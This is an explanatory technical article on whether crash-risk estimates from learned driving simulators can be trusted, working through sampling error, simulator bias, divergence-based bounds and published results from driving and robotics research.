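# Learned simulators for testing self-driving cars: when their estimates of crash risk can be trusted

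## What is being estimated, and why a learned simulator is used

A driving simulator is a computer program in which self-driving software drives a virtual car on virtual roads. Developers rely on simulators because real crashes are rare and costly, while a program can run thousands of drives at once and repeat any of them exactly. Engineers used to build the simulated world by hand, with modelled streets and other cars that followed simple formulas. Many developers now use learned simulators, in which neural networks trained on recordings of real driving generate the traffic, the sensor data (camera images, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses), or both.

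Among other things, developers want a simulator to estimate how often a self-driving car will crash. Any number a simulator produces describes the simulated world, and it holds for real roads only as far as the simulator reproduces real driving in the situations where the car fails. How hard that condition is to meet depends on what exactly the number measures.

### Failure probability and the operational distribution

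The self-driving software, or the software together with its vehicle, is the driving system under test. Its failure probability is the chance that a randomly drawn piece of real operation ends in a failure. The assessor decides beforehand what counts as a failure (any crash, an injury, a death, even a near miss) and what counts as a piece of operation. It can be a mile, or it can be a scenario: a short episode such as a merge or a left turn, including everything the other road users do in it. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the per-scenario version as an integral:

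$$\theta = \int_{D} I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

Here $x$ is one fully specified scenario, and $D$ is the set of all scenarios within the conditions the developer designed the system for. $I(x)$ equals 1 if the system fails in $x$ and 0 otherwise. $Op(x)$ is the operational distribution, which gives how often $x$ occurs in the real world. So $\theta$ is the expected value of $I$, an average that weights each scenario by its real-world frequency.

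The failure rate $\theta$ depends on how often each type of scenario occurs (its weight) as well as how often the system fails in it. Suppose a system fails in one of every 100,000 unprotected left turns and in one of every 10 million other scenarios. In a city where these turns make up 1% of scenarios, $\theta$ is about 2 in 10 million. In a city where they make up 5%, $\theta$ for the same system is about 6 in 10 million.

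Nobody can write down $Op$ for a real city, but one can sample from it, and plain Monte Carlo estimation needs nothing more. Draw $N$ scenarios at random from the distribution, run the driving system in each, count the failures $k$, and take $k/N$ as the estimate. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the price of this simplicity. For a true failure probability $p$, the typical relative error of the estimate is

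$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

so reaching a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $N = 1/(p\varepsilon^2)$ draws. With $p$ at 2 in a million and $\varepsilon$ at 10%, that is 50 million draws. The count of failures is what matters here: 50 million draws yield about 100 failures, and 100 failures give 10% error whatever the value of $p$, as long as it is small.

A test that produces no failures gives an estimated failure probability of zero, which is not credible, but it also gives an upper bound. A system with failure probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $n$ gives $n = \ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$, which is about $3/p$ for small $p$ because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. So $n$ trials without a failure put a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure probability. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It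 assumes that trials are independent and that $p$ stays constant, and Zhao and colleagues point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break both assumptions.

### What road miles can establish

The obvious way to sample from the operational distribution is to drive. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its human benchmark. By the formula above, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that benchmark. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

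Crashes of all kinds are far more common than deaths, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles. Suppose the benchmark is 2 crashes per million miles, close to the 1.9 reported crashes per million that Kalra and Paddock use. By the rule of three, showing that a car meets this benchmark takes 3 divided by 0.000002, or 1.5 million crash-free miles, which the same hundred cars would cover in under a month. But a car that crashes half as often as the benchmark, once per million miles, has only a 22% chance of completing 1.5 million miles without a crash. A developer who expects some crashes has to estimate the rate instead. An estimate within 20% of the truth, at 95% confidence, takes $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or 96 observed crashes, which means 48 million miles at the benchmark rate.

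| What the miles should show | Deaths, 1.09 per 100 million miles (Kalra and Paddock) | Crashes, 2 per million miles (same formulas) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 1.5 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 48 million miles |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 62 million miles |

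A decade later, one fleet has driven distances on this scale. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Real driving now provides an estimate of its crash rate. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American insurers' research institute IIHS, reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. With 64 crashes, Waymo's rate is known to within about 25%.

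Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. According to *Data*, a 2026 report on an Arizona news site, federal filings for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo car. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle, whose driver fled. Whether this counts as a failure of the driving system depends on the definition, but the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault. A single death in all 271.3 million miles would raise the 95% upper bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, or 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human benchmark of 1.09. The filings cover only one year of the driving, so the total number of deaths may be higher, which would raise the bound further. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026)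 notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Road data also has a timing problem that more miles do not solve. The IIHS study covers driving from 2021 to 2024, so its results apply to the software used in those years. A developer deciding whether to release next month's version wants an estimate before that version carries anyone. Simulation can provide one quickly. The simulator that O'Kelly and colleagues built in 2018 ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, a thousand processors would cover 48 million miles of driving at 25 miles per hour in under three days.

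### The parts of a simulator

A full driving simulator has five parts. The road is usually a detailed map of a real place. A traffic model moves every other car, cyclist and pedestrian. A sensor model produces what the car's cameras and lidar would pick up, and a vehicle dynamics model turns steering and braking commands into motion. The fifth part is the driving system under test, which should be the same software that runs in the real car.

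These parts run in a loop, typically ten times per simulated second. The sensor model produces data from the current scene, the driving system chooses an action, the dynamics model moves the car, the traffic model moves everyone else, and the new scene goes back to the sensor model. One pass from a given starting state to the end of the episode is a rollout. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, a public competition for traffic models, write each step as a product of two distributions:

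$$q^{\text{world}}(o_t \mid o_{<t}) = \pi(o_t^{\text{AV}} \mid o_{<t})\; q(o_t^{\text{env}} \mid o_{<t})$$

The factor $\pi$ is the tested car's behaviour, the factor $q$ is the traffic model, and $o_{<t}$ is everything that has happened so far, along with the map and the traffic signals. Both factors depend on this shared history, so the car and the surrounding traffic can react to each other. Because the factors are separate, a developer can replace the driving system without changing the traffic model.

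Machine learning has replaced older methods mainly for simulating the traffic and the sensors. Maps still come from surveys of real streets, and equations of motion are usually enough for the dynamics. Learned traffic consists of sim agents, simulated road users whose behaviour comes from a model trained on recordings. The main alternative is rule-based drivers, such as those of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. In their survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) find that such formulas capture aggregate traffic but do not reproduce well how much individual drivers differ. This is a serious defect for estimating crash risk, because crashes tend to involve a driver who did something unusual.

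Two kinds of learned model produce simulated sensor data. A reconstruction-based simulator rebuilds one recorded scene in three dimensions and renders it from new viewpoints. A generative world model synthesises future sensor data from past data and the car's actions. Many simulators skip sensor data and give the driving system a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Montali and colleagues do this to save computation, but such a test leaves out any crash that begins with the car failing to detect something.

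### Why replaying a recording is not enough

Learned simulators are used because recordings are realistic only while the tested car does exactly what the recording car did. In log replay, the simulator puts the driving system into a recorded scene and moves all other road users along the paths they actually took. But a new driving system will brake a little earlier or choose another lane, and from then on the other road users are still responding to the recording car's movements. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) notes that replay cannot adapt, so any deviation breaks the interaction.

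Much of the resulting error consists of false alarms. If the tested car slows down where the recording car did not, a replayed car behind it does not brake in response and hits it. Montali and colleagues conclude that replayed traffic is much more aggressive than real drivers, while rule-based traffic gives way too readily. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took recorded scenes, used a planning model to generate a different but drivable path for the recording car, and replayed all other road users. The car collided with at least one replayed road user in 83.46% of 2,636 scenarios. They chose paths that put pressure on the surrounding traffic, so this figure does not estimate how often replay goes wrong in ordinary driving.

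Replay can also hide danger. Say a driver in the recording slowed down to let the recording car merge. The replayed driver slows down again even if the tested car hesitates and arrives two seconds late, by which time a real driver might have given up waiting.

The remedy is closed-loop simulation, in which the tested car's actions change both what happens next and what its sensors receive. This requires simulated traffic that reacts to the car, as well as new sensor data. A recorded image shows the scene only from where the camera was, so a car that has moved two metres to the left of that position needs images that no camera took.

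How those images look can determine whether the tested car crashes. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt nine recorded street scenes and removed all moving road users except one vehicle, which cut in front of the tested car, approached it head-on, or stood facing it. When an established reconstruction method drew the vehicle from the few angles in the recording, the camera-based driving system collided in 42 of 54 rollouts (78%). When a generative model filled in the unseen sides, it collided in 20 of 54 (37%). The driving software and the vehicle's position were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how that one vehicle was rendered. Nobody staged these encounters with a real car, so we don't know which result is closer to the truth.

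### Three uses of simulation

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to learn. Finding faults is the least demanding use. Zhao and colleagues classify it as debug testing, in which the tester deliberately picks hard cases and typically ignores the operational distribution. A fault found in simulation is useful if engineers can confirm that the situation could really occur, and a false alarm wastes only a little of their time. But the number of faults found is a poor guide to risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were of a kind that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing even many such faults would barely change $\theta$.

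To rank software versions, a simulator has to get their order right, but it can be wrong about their crash rates. If it doubles every version's crash rate, the version with the lowest rate still ranks first. This is why some researchers still use log replay for comparisons despite its faults. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its model among reactive traffic but tests it against replayed traffic, on the grounds that replay is reproducible and that reactive agents' errors would affect the score. *DriveE2E* (2025) also uses replayed traffic, with newly generated sensor data. A ranking is still correct as long as the simulator's errors affect all versions equally, but they may not. Simulated drivers who always give way will make the more assertive of two versions look safer than it is. Replayed drivers don't brake in response to the car,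 which counts against the more cautious version.

Estimating absolute risk is the use that Montali and colleagues call one of the most promising, and it gets no help from errors that cancel. The gap between the simulated estimate and the truth has two components:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{sim}} - \theta_{\text{real}} = (\hat\theta_{\text{sim}} - \theta_{\text{sim}}) + (\theta_{\text{sim}} - \theta_{\text{real}})$$

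The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks with more rollouts. Importance sampling shrinks it faster by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and reweighting the results. The second bracket is simulator bias, which more rollouts do not reduce. Suppose a car crashes twice per million miles on real roads and once per million in the simulator. A billion simulated miles would produce about 1,000 crashes and a 95% interval of roughly 0.94 to 1.06 per million, which is narrow but far below the real rate of 2 per million.

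O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probability is meaningful only to the extent that one can estimate the underlying distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour. This is a demanding requirement for rare failures. For example, a traffic model might leave out one kind of violent cut-in that happens once per million miles on real roads and always ends in a crash. Average speeds and following distances would barely change, but the estimated crash rate would fall from two per million miles to one.

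## How simulator error becomes error in the risk estimate

Each of the several ways to define a simulator's accuracy puts a different limit on its bias. For rare failures, most of these limits are too loose to be useful unless the remaining error is extremely small.

A trajectory is everything that happens in one scenario, including the movements of the tested car and all other road users. Let $P$ be the distribution of trajectories on real roads, $Q$ the distribution in the simulator, and $F$ the set of trajectories that end in a failure. Then $P(F)$ is the true failure probability, and $Q(F)$ is the value that the simulator's estimate converges to as the number of rollouts grows. The derivations below use standard inequalities. Their numbers are worked examples, not measurements, unless the text names a source.

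### Sampling error and simulator bias

An estimate $\hat\theta$ from $N$ independent rollouts has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{Q(F)\,(1-Q(F))}{N} + \big(Q(F)-P(F)\big)^2$$

The left term comes from sampling error and the right term from simulator bias. More rollouts stop helping roughly when the two are equal. Suppose the simulated failure probability is 1 in a million per scenario and the true one is 2 in a million. Sampling error already equals the bias after a million rollouts, when the simulator has produced about one crash. If the true value is only 10% above the simulated one, this takes 100 million rollouts. Importance sampling reaches that point with fewer rollouts.

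He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, trace the bias to the estimated dynamics of the tested system and its surroundings. They warn that errors in either estimate can make the simulated risk too low. Comparing the simulator with real drives can show how large the bias is, which simulation alone cannot do. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that the data from real drives have their own sampling error.

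An error bar on the risk estimate should cover both sampling error and simulator error. Auffray, Barbillon and Marin (2011) give an example in *Bounding rare event probabilities in computer experiments*. They bounded the probability that a load released from an aircraft would hit the aircraft, using a flight program too slow to run often. Even if no run had produced a hit, a 90% upper bound of 1 in 100,000 would have taken more than 230,000 runs. They instead fitted a fast statistical approximation to a small number of runs and used it to identify a region of inputs where a hit seemed possible. Their upper bound adds one term for sampling error inside that region and another for failures outside it that the approximation might have missed. The second term assumes that the program's output varies like a particular kind of random function. It covers only the approximation's error relative to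 the flight program, not the program's error relative to real flight.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Failure is an event, so it follows at once that

$$|Q(F)-P(F)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Even a small distance between the real and simulated distributions allows a large relative error in the risk estimate. At a distance of 0.01, an ideal classifier shown one trajectory, equally likely to be real or simulated, would identify its source correctly only 50.5% of the time. The inequality still allows an error of 0.01 in the failure probability, so if the true risk is 1 in a million, the simulated risk could be anything from zero to about 1%.

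To guarantee that the simulator does not understate this risk by more than a factor of two, the distance must be at most half the risk, or 0.0000005. The ideal classifier would then be right 50.000025% of the time. Distinguishing that success rate from chance would take roughly 15 trillion trajectories.

Some simulators have errors as large as the inequality allows. For example, a simulator could match reality except that it never produces a failure and makes every other trajectory very slightly more likely to compensate. If the true risk is 1 in a million, the simulator's total variation distance from reality is also 1 in a million. Its risk estimate is zero, so its error equals that distance.

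### How small errors add up over a scenario

Learned traffic models predict one step at a time, so developers usually know something about their error per step. An eight-second scenario at ten steps per second has 80 steps. Suppose that after any history, the model's distribution for the next step is within a total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the real one. Now pair a real rollout with a simulated one and let both take the same next step as often as the two distributions permit. At each step they part with probability at most $\varepsilon$. After $T$ steps, therefore,

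$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon$$

If the error per step, $\varepsilon$, is 0.001, the bound for an 80-step scenario is 7.7%. To lower that bound to 0.0000005, the error per step must be about 6 in a billion.

Errors also add up across road users. If 20 road users each choose their next movement independently, given what has happened so far, the error allowed for each one at each step falls to about 3 in 10 billion. If their simultaneous choices actually depend on one another, a model that treats them as independent adds further error. The tested car adds no error of its own as long as the simulator runs the real driving software on the right inputs. When the simulator also generates camera images or lidar data, errors in those inputs add to the total at every step.

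Published bounds show the same growth. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training robots safely in simulation, bounds a robot's real-world cost by its simulated cost plus a penalty for the simulator's error. The penalty multiplies the error per step by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight that each step gets relative to the one before. When $\gamma$ is 0.9875, which corresponds to looking about 80 steps ahead, the multiplier is 79.

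### KL divergence

The KL divergence is closer to what developers actually train on. It is the average log-likelihood lost when one distribution stands in for the true one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A gap of 0.01 nats per scenario means the simulator assigns a typical real scenario a probability about 1% lower than its true probability.

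To turn this into a statement about risk, sort all trajectories into two groups, failures and non-failures. Grouping discards detail, and discarding detail can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. This is the data-processing inequality, and here it gives

$$P(F)\ln\frac{P(F)}{Q(F)} + (1-P(F))\ln\frac{1-P(F)}{1-Q(F)} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$$

If the simulator understates a small risk by a factor $k$, the left side is approximately $P(F)\,(\ln k - 1 + 1/k)$. The inequality rules out a given $k$ only if this quantity exceeds the KL divergence. With a true risk of 1 in a million and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, $\ln k$ can be as large as about 10,000. Since $k$ can then have more than 4,000 digits, the inequality puts no practical limit on how much the simulator can understate the risk.

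Excluding an understatement by more than a factor of two requires a gap below 0.19 millionths of a nat, or about $2\times10^{-7}$. KL divergence also adds up over steps, and over road users if they move independently given the history, so this allowance can be shared out:

| Largest understatement still possible, true risk 1 in a million | Nats per scenario | Nats per step, 80 steps | Nats per step and road user, 20 road users |
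|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | $1.6\times10^{-8}$ | $2.0\times10^{-10}$ | $9.8\times10^{-12}$ |
| Factor of 2 | $1.9\times10^{-7}$ | $2.4\times10^{-9}$ | $1.2\times10^{-10}$ |
| Factor of 10 | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | $1.8\times10^{-8}$ | $8.8\times10^{-10}$ |
| Factor of 1,000 | $5.9\times10^{-6}$ | $7.4\times10^{-8}$ | $3.7\times10^{-9}$ |

Choosing a more common failure relaxes the requirement, while tolerating a much larger understatement of the risk hardly does. For example, if the gap is 0.01 nats and the true risk is 1 in 100, as it might be for a mild near miss, the simulator can understate the risk by at most a factor of about six.

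An assessor knows the simulated risk and wants an upper bound on the real one. If the simulated risk is 1 in a million and the gap is 0.01 nats, the same inequality allows a real risk of up to 1.6 in 1,000.

These are worst cases, in which all of the simulator's error falls on the failures. But ordinary errors of this size also distort the risk estimate. Suppose the tested car crashes whenever the car ahead brakes harder than some threshold, and that braking strength follows a normal distribution. In the simulator, the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the average, so the crash probability is 1 in a million. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger, the real probability is nearly 8 in a million. The KL divergence between these two normal distributions is 0.0097 nats.

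Divergence scales made for other purposes can therefore mislead. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for checking whether test data for aircraft software follow the intended distribution of operating conditions. It compares one parameter at a time and rates a divergence below 0.05 as "Excellent". That threshold is about 260,000 times the allowance for a factor of two in the table. The paper describes its thresholds as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. The scale may work well for finding gaps in a dataset, but it would not detect missing rare events. To keep the divergence finite, the method gives every empty category a probability of 1 in a million. A category that should have exactly that probability, but never occurs in the data, then adds almost nothing to the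 score.

Developers also cannot compute a model's KL divergence from the true distribution. They can compute the average log-likelihood that the model gives to recordings kept out of its training, but they would have to subtract this from the true distribution's own average log-likelihood, which nobody knows. These recordings can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not how far the better one is from reality.

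Scores on held-out data can even favour the wrong model. If the risk of failure is 1 in a million per scenario, a set of 100,000 held-out scenarios has a 90% chance of containing no failures. On such a set, a simulator that is perfect except that it never produces failures scores slightly higher than the true distribution would, because it spreads the probability of failures over the other scenarios.

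Finally, the average in $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ is over real trajectories in which the new software drives the car. Recordings of human drivers or older software contain different histories, so a small error on those recordings does not establish a small error in the situations that the new software gets into.

### Bounds on the relative error

What an assessor needs is an error that is small compared with $P(F)$ itself. The chi-square divergence goes some way towards this. It is the average squared relative difference between the two distributions:

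$$\chi^2(Q,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

The bias $Q(F)-P(F)$ is the average, over real trajectories, of $Q/P-1$ multiplied by an indicator that equals 1 for failures and 0 otherwise. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of the indicator is just $P(F)$, so

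$$|Q(F)-P(F)| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(Q,P)\,P(F)}$$

Unlike the total variation bound, the chi-square bound shrinks as failures become rarer, but only in proportion to the square root of their probability. If the chi-square divergence is 0.01 and the risk is 1 in a million, the bound allows an error of up to 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the risk. To guarantee an error of at most half that risk, the divergence must be at most $2.5\times10^{-7}$.

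Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) find the same square root in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, which examines how much a rare event's probability changes with a model's parameters. The usual variance-based bound on the relative change grows as $P(F)^{-1/2}$, and they call it "rather useless" for rare events.

A bound on the density ratio avoids the problem. The density ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ is how many times more or less likely a trajectory is in the simulator than in reality. If it lies between $a$ and $b$ for every trajectory in $F$, then adding up over $F$ gives

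$$a\,P(F) \le Q(F) \le b\,P(F)$$

If the simulator gives each trajectory that ends in failure between half and twice its real probability, the risk estimate is within a factor of two of the real risk, however rare failures are. The estimate doesn't depend on how well the simulator reproduces trajectories that don't end in failure.

As long as the simulator produces no failures that are impossible in reality, $Q(F)/P(F)$ equals the average density ratio over real failures. For example, if a simulator produces half of all real crashes at the right frequency and the other half at a tenth of it, its estimate is 55% of the true risk. The risk estimate therefore depends on the simulator's accuracy on real failures, which is also the hardest to check because recordings contain so few of them.

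Between these two kinds of bound lies a whole family. In the notation used here, a result from Dupuis and colleagues bounds the real risk by the simulated one for any $a$ greater than 1:

$$P(F) \le \left(\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{a}\right]\right)^{1/a} Q(F)^{\,1-1/a}$$

The first factor is at least 1, so with a simulated risk of 1 in a million, setting $a$ to 2 can never give a ceiling below 1 in 1,000. A ceiling of 2 in a million requires $a$ to be at least about 20. The bound then depends on the average of the twentieth power of the density ratio. The trajectories that the simulator makes far too rare dominate that average, so the bound still depends on the simulator's worst omissions, which this approach was meant to avoid checking.

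### Distances between trajectories

All of these measures compare probabilities and ignore how similar two trajectories are. If every simulated car drives one centimetre further to the left than its real counterpart, the total variation distance can reach its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is small for such an error, because it is the least average distance that the trajectories of one distribution must be moved to turn that distribution into the other.

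A small Wasserstein distance between simulated and real trajectories limits the error in the average of any quantity that changes gradually with the trajectory, but not the error in the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as a crash. Suppose two cars always pass with a centimetre to spare in the simulator and always scrape each other in reality. The distance is only about a centimetre, yet the crash probability is 0 in the simulator and 1 in reality.

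A safety margin provides such a quantity. Let $m$ be the smallest gap between the tested car and anything else, with a crash at $m = 0$. Define a score that is 1 at a crash, falls in a straight line as the gap widens, and reaches 0 at a gap of $\delta$. Moving a trajectory by some distance changes this score by at most that distance divided by $\delta$, provided the distance counts the movement of every vehicle. The real crash probability is at most the real average score. This is at most the simulated average score plus $W/\delta$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. Hence

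$$P(\text{crash}) \le Q(m \le \delta) + \frac{W}{\delta}$$

This approach has two drawbacks. Simulated near misses now count as crashes, and the second term is large unless the simulator is extremely precise. With $\delta$ at half a metre and an average displacement of one centimetre, $W/\delta$ is 2%. Reducing it to 1 in a million would require an average displacement of half a micrometre.

As and colleagues make a milder assumption. Their bound needs the expected future cost to change gradually with the current state, even if the cost itself is all or nothing. Randomness can make this true, since a car that starts a centimetre further left may have only a slightly different probability of crashing two seconds later. They cannot compute the distance between their simulators and the real world, so they use the disagreement among simulators with different physical parameters, such as friction,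 instead. This works if reality lies close to the range of those simulators, but the disagreement does not reflect effects that all of them leave out.

### What failure-free driving cannot exclude

Every bound so far assumes that the distance between simulator and reality is known, but real data can establish only so much about it. By the rule of three, if $n$ real scenarios contain no failures, the failure risk could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Neither training a simulator on those scenarios nor running it a billion times changes this limit.

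Suppose a developer has 10,000 recorded scenarios without a failure, and a simulator built from them estimates the risk at 1 in a million per scenario. If that estimate is correct, the chance of recording 10,000 scenarios without a failure was 99%. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance was still 90%, so the recordings barely distinguish between the two. At 95% confidence, they rule out only risks above 3 in 10,000. Any claim of a lower risk rests on assumptions built into the simulator, which may be good but are not supported by the absence of failures in the recordings.

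The missing mass is the total probability of all outcomes that a sample does not contain. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can estimate it with reliably small relative error for every possible distribution, even as the sample grows. The proof constructs pairs of distributions that can yield the same sample although their missing masses differ by a factor of 7 to 5. Given that sample, any method must return the same estimate for both, so it is wrong about at least one. The same impossibility holds for the probability that the next measurement will exceed every earlier one, which is closer to the case of an unusually violent manoeuvre.

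The theorem rules out a guarantee for all distributions, but it does not show that every estimate is bad, and the error it establishes is modest. Mossel and Ohannessian also describe when estimation works. If the probabilities of rarer outcomes fall slowly enough, as in a power law, the share of the sample made up of outcomes seen exactly once is a simple estimate that converges. If 200 out of 100,000 recorded scenarios were each the only one of their type, the next scenario would have about a 0.2% chance of being of a new type. This gives some idea of how much a set of recordings leaves out, but not of how often the tested car would crash in the missing scenarios.

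### Crashes made of common parts

Developers reasonably argue that a learned simulator can produce crashes at the right rate without having seen any, because it can learn the separate events that combine to cause them. A crash may result from a driver who looks away, a car ahead that brakes, and a wet road. Each of these is common enough to appear in recordings many times, and the laws of motion determine what happens when they coincide.

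*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) considers failures that need two rare conditions at once, with probabilities $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, so that the failure has probability $\delta\varepsilon$. Sampling such a failure directly takes on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon)$ attempts. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes far fewer recordings. If each condition occurs in 1 of 1,000 scenarios, 100,000 recordings contain about 100 examples of each, which is enough to estimate the failure probability to within about 14% if the two conditions are independent. Estimating it directly to within 10% would take 100 million recordings.

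The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the two conditions are independent. If they are, the 100,000 recordings would contain on average only 0.1 cases in which both occur. But low sun, for example, might dazzle both a human driver and the tested car's camera. If one condition makes the other ten times as likely, the true risk is ten times the estimate, and there is still a 37% chance that the recordings contain no case of both.

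The reply also depends on three other assumptions. The simulator must include every combination that contributes much to the risk, including ones nobody has thought of. A model trained mostly on ordinary driving must correctly predict how people behave in emergencies, when a driver about to be hit may brake, swerve or freeze. And the vehicle model must be accurate at the limits of tyre grip, where ordinary driving provides few measurements.

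Over a whole trajectory, the density ratio is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose only one other road user matters, and the model's errors all push in the same direction, for example because simulated drivers are always slightly too attentive. For the estimate to stay within a factor of two over 80 steps, each step's probability must be accurate to about 0.9%. If the errors at different steps are independent and as often too high as too low, they partly cancel, and a typical error of 8% per step is small enough. These accuracies look far more attainable than $2\times10^{-7}$ nats, but the model must achieve them along the paths that lead to crashes, and its average accuracy in normal traffic does not show that it does. Measuring crash rates in simulated traffic is one way to find out whether the errors cancel.

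This reply is the best available justification for a claim below $3/n$. It also changes which evidence matters, because test-track measurements of braking on wet roads, or recordings of how drivers react in near misses, can support the assumptions directly. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar position. A small real sample will usually contain no failures, so a simulator that also underestimates the failure rate can pass a comparison with it, even under their own criterion of Risk Estimation Fidelity. Showing that the simulator is faithful therefore requires evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development, combined with the test results.

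### What published bounds deliver

Engineers in other fields have proved bounds that do control the relative error, under conditions that show what driving simulators lack. Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2021), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, study systems in which random inputs go into a physical equation and failure occurs when the result crosses a threshold. A typical case is the flow of groundwater around a store of radioactive waste. A computer solves the equation only approximately, on a grid of cell size $h$. They note that a bound on the absolute error is of limited interest when failure probabilities are small, and they prove

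$$|P_f - P_{f,h}| \le \hat C\,h^s\,P^{\text{FORM}}_{f,h}$$

Here $P_f$ is the true failure probability and $P_{f,h}$ is the computed one. The exponent $s$ describes how fast the solution improves as the grid gets finer. The last factor approximates the failure probability using the first-order reliability method, which is standard in engineering. The method finds the most likely input that causes a failure, replaces the boundary of the failure region there with a flat plane, and computes the probability beyond the plane. This factor is small for rare failures, so the bound on the error is small too. When the approximation equals the failure probability, the result bounds the relative error.

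This works because an inaccurate solution only moves the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. For a normally distributed input and a risk of 1 in a million, moving the boundary by 0.14 standard deviations changes the risk by about a factor of two. A finer grid can keep the boundary from moving by anywhere near that much.

The theorem assumes that the inputs follow a known normal distribution, or one that a known formula can convert to a normal distribution. It also assumes that the calculation's error stays within a fixed limit for every input, and that the failure region is convex, meaning that any input between two failing inputs also fails. A learned traffic model has to estimate the distribution of inputs, and the braking strength example shows how a 10% error in the spread can affect the risk estimate. The failure region may also not be convex, because driving software may handle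 a cut-in at 50 kilometres per hour but fail at 40 and 60. Wagner and colleagues have a version of the result that doesn't require convexity, but it bounds the error of the first-order approximation, not the error in the failure probability itself.

Robotics researchers have instead tried to measure the gap on real machines. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) put a small wheeled robot into random starting positions, gave it random commands, and compared its position one time step later with the prediction of a simple model. They took the largest discrepancy among 600 trials as the gap. By the rule of three again (3/600 = 0.5%), at least 99.5% of further trials would stay within that gap, with 95% confidence.

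That guarantee covers a single step. Over 80 steps, up to 40% of runs could leave the permitted range at least once. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million would take about 240 million trials. The guarantee also assumes that the trials are independent draws from one fixed distribution of positions and commands. A controller in use produces its own distribution, so the guarantee may not hold for it.

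Akella and colleagues then added random disturbances to their model, up to the size of the gap, and looked for controllers that succeeded at least 99% of the time in simulation. Since they drew the disturbances evenly from the permitted range, the 99% applies to real robots only if real disturbances behave similarly. In hardware tests, the wheeled robots completed all 40 runs and a four-legged robot completed all 10. These results are encouraging for a method that needed no tuning on the real machines, but by themselves they are compatible with failure rates of up to 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one.

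A single number for the gap between simulator and reality is crude, because a model may be accurate at low speed and poor in a sharp turn. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) replaces it with a function that gives a separate bound for each state and command. The method assumes that outcomes change gradually with the state and that their random variation has a known limit. In the paper's main test, a controller for a small wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed with an earlier version of the method, which ignored randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The controller designed with the new version had no collisions in 1,000 runs, so its simulated collision rate is probably below about 0.3%, by the rule of three.

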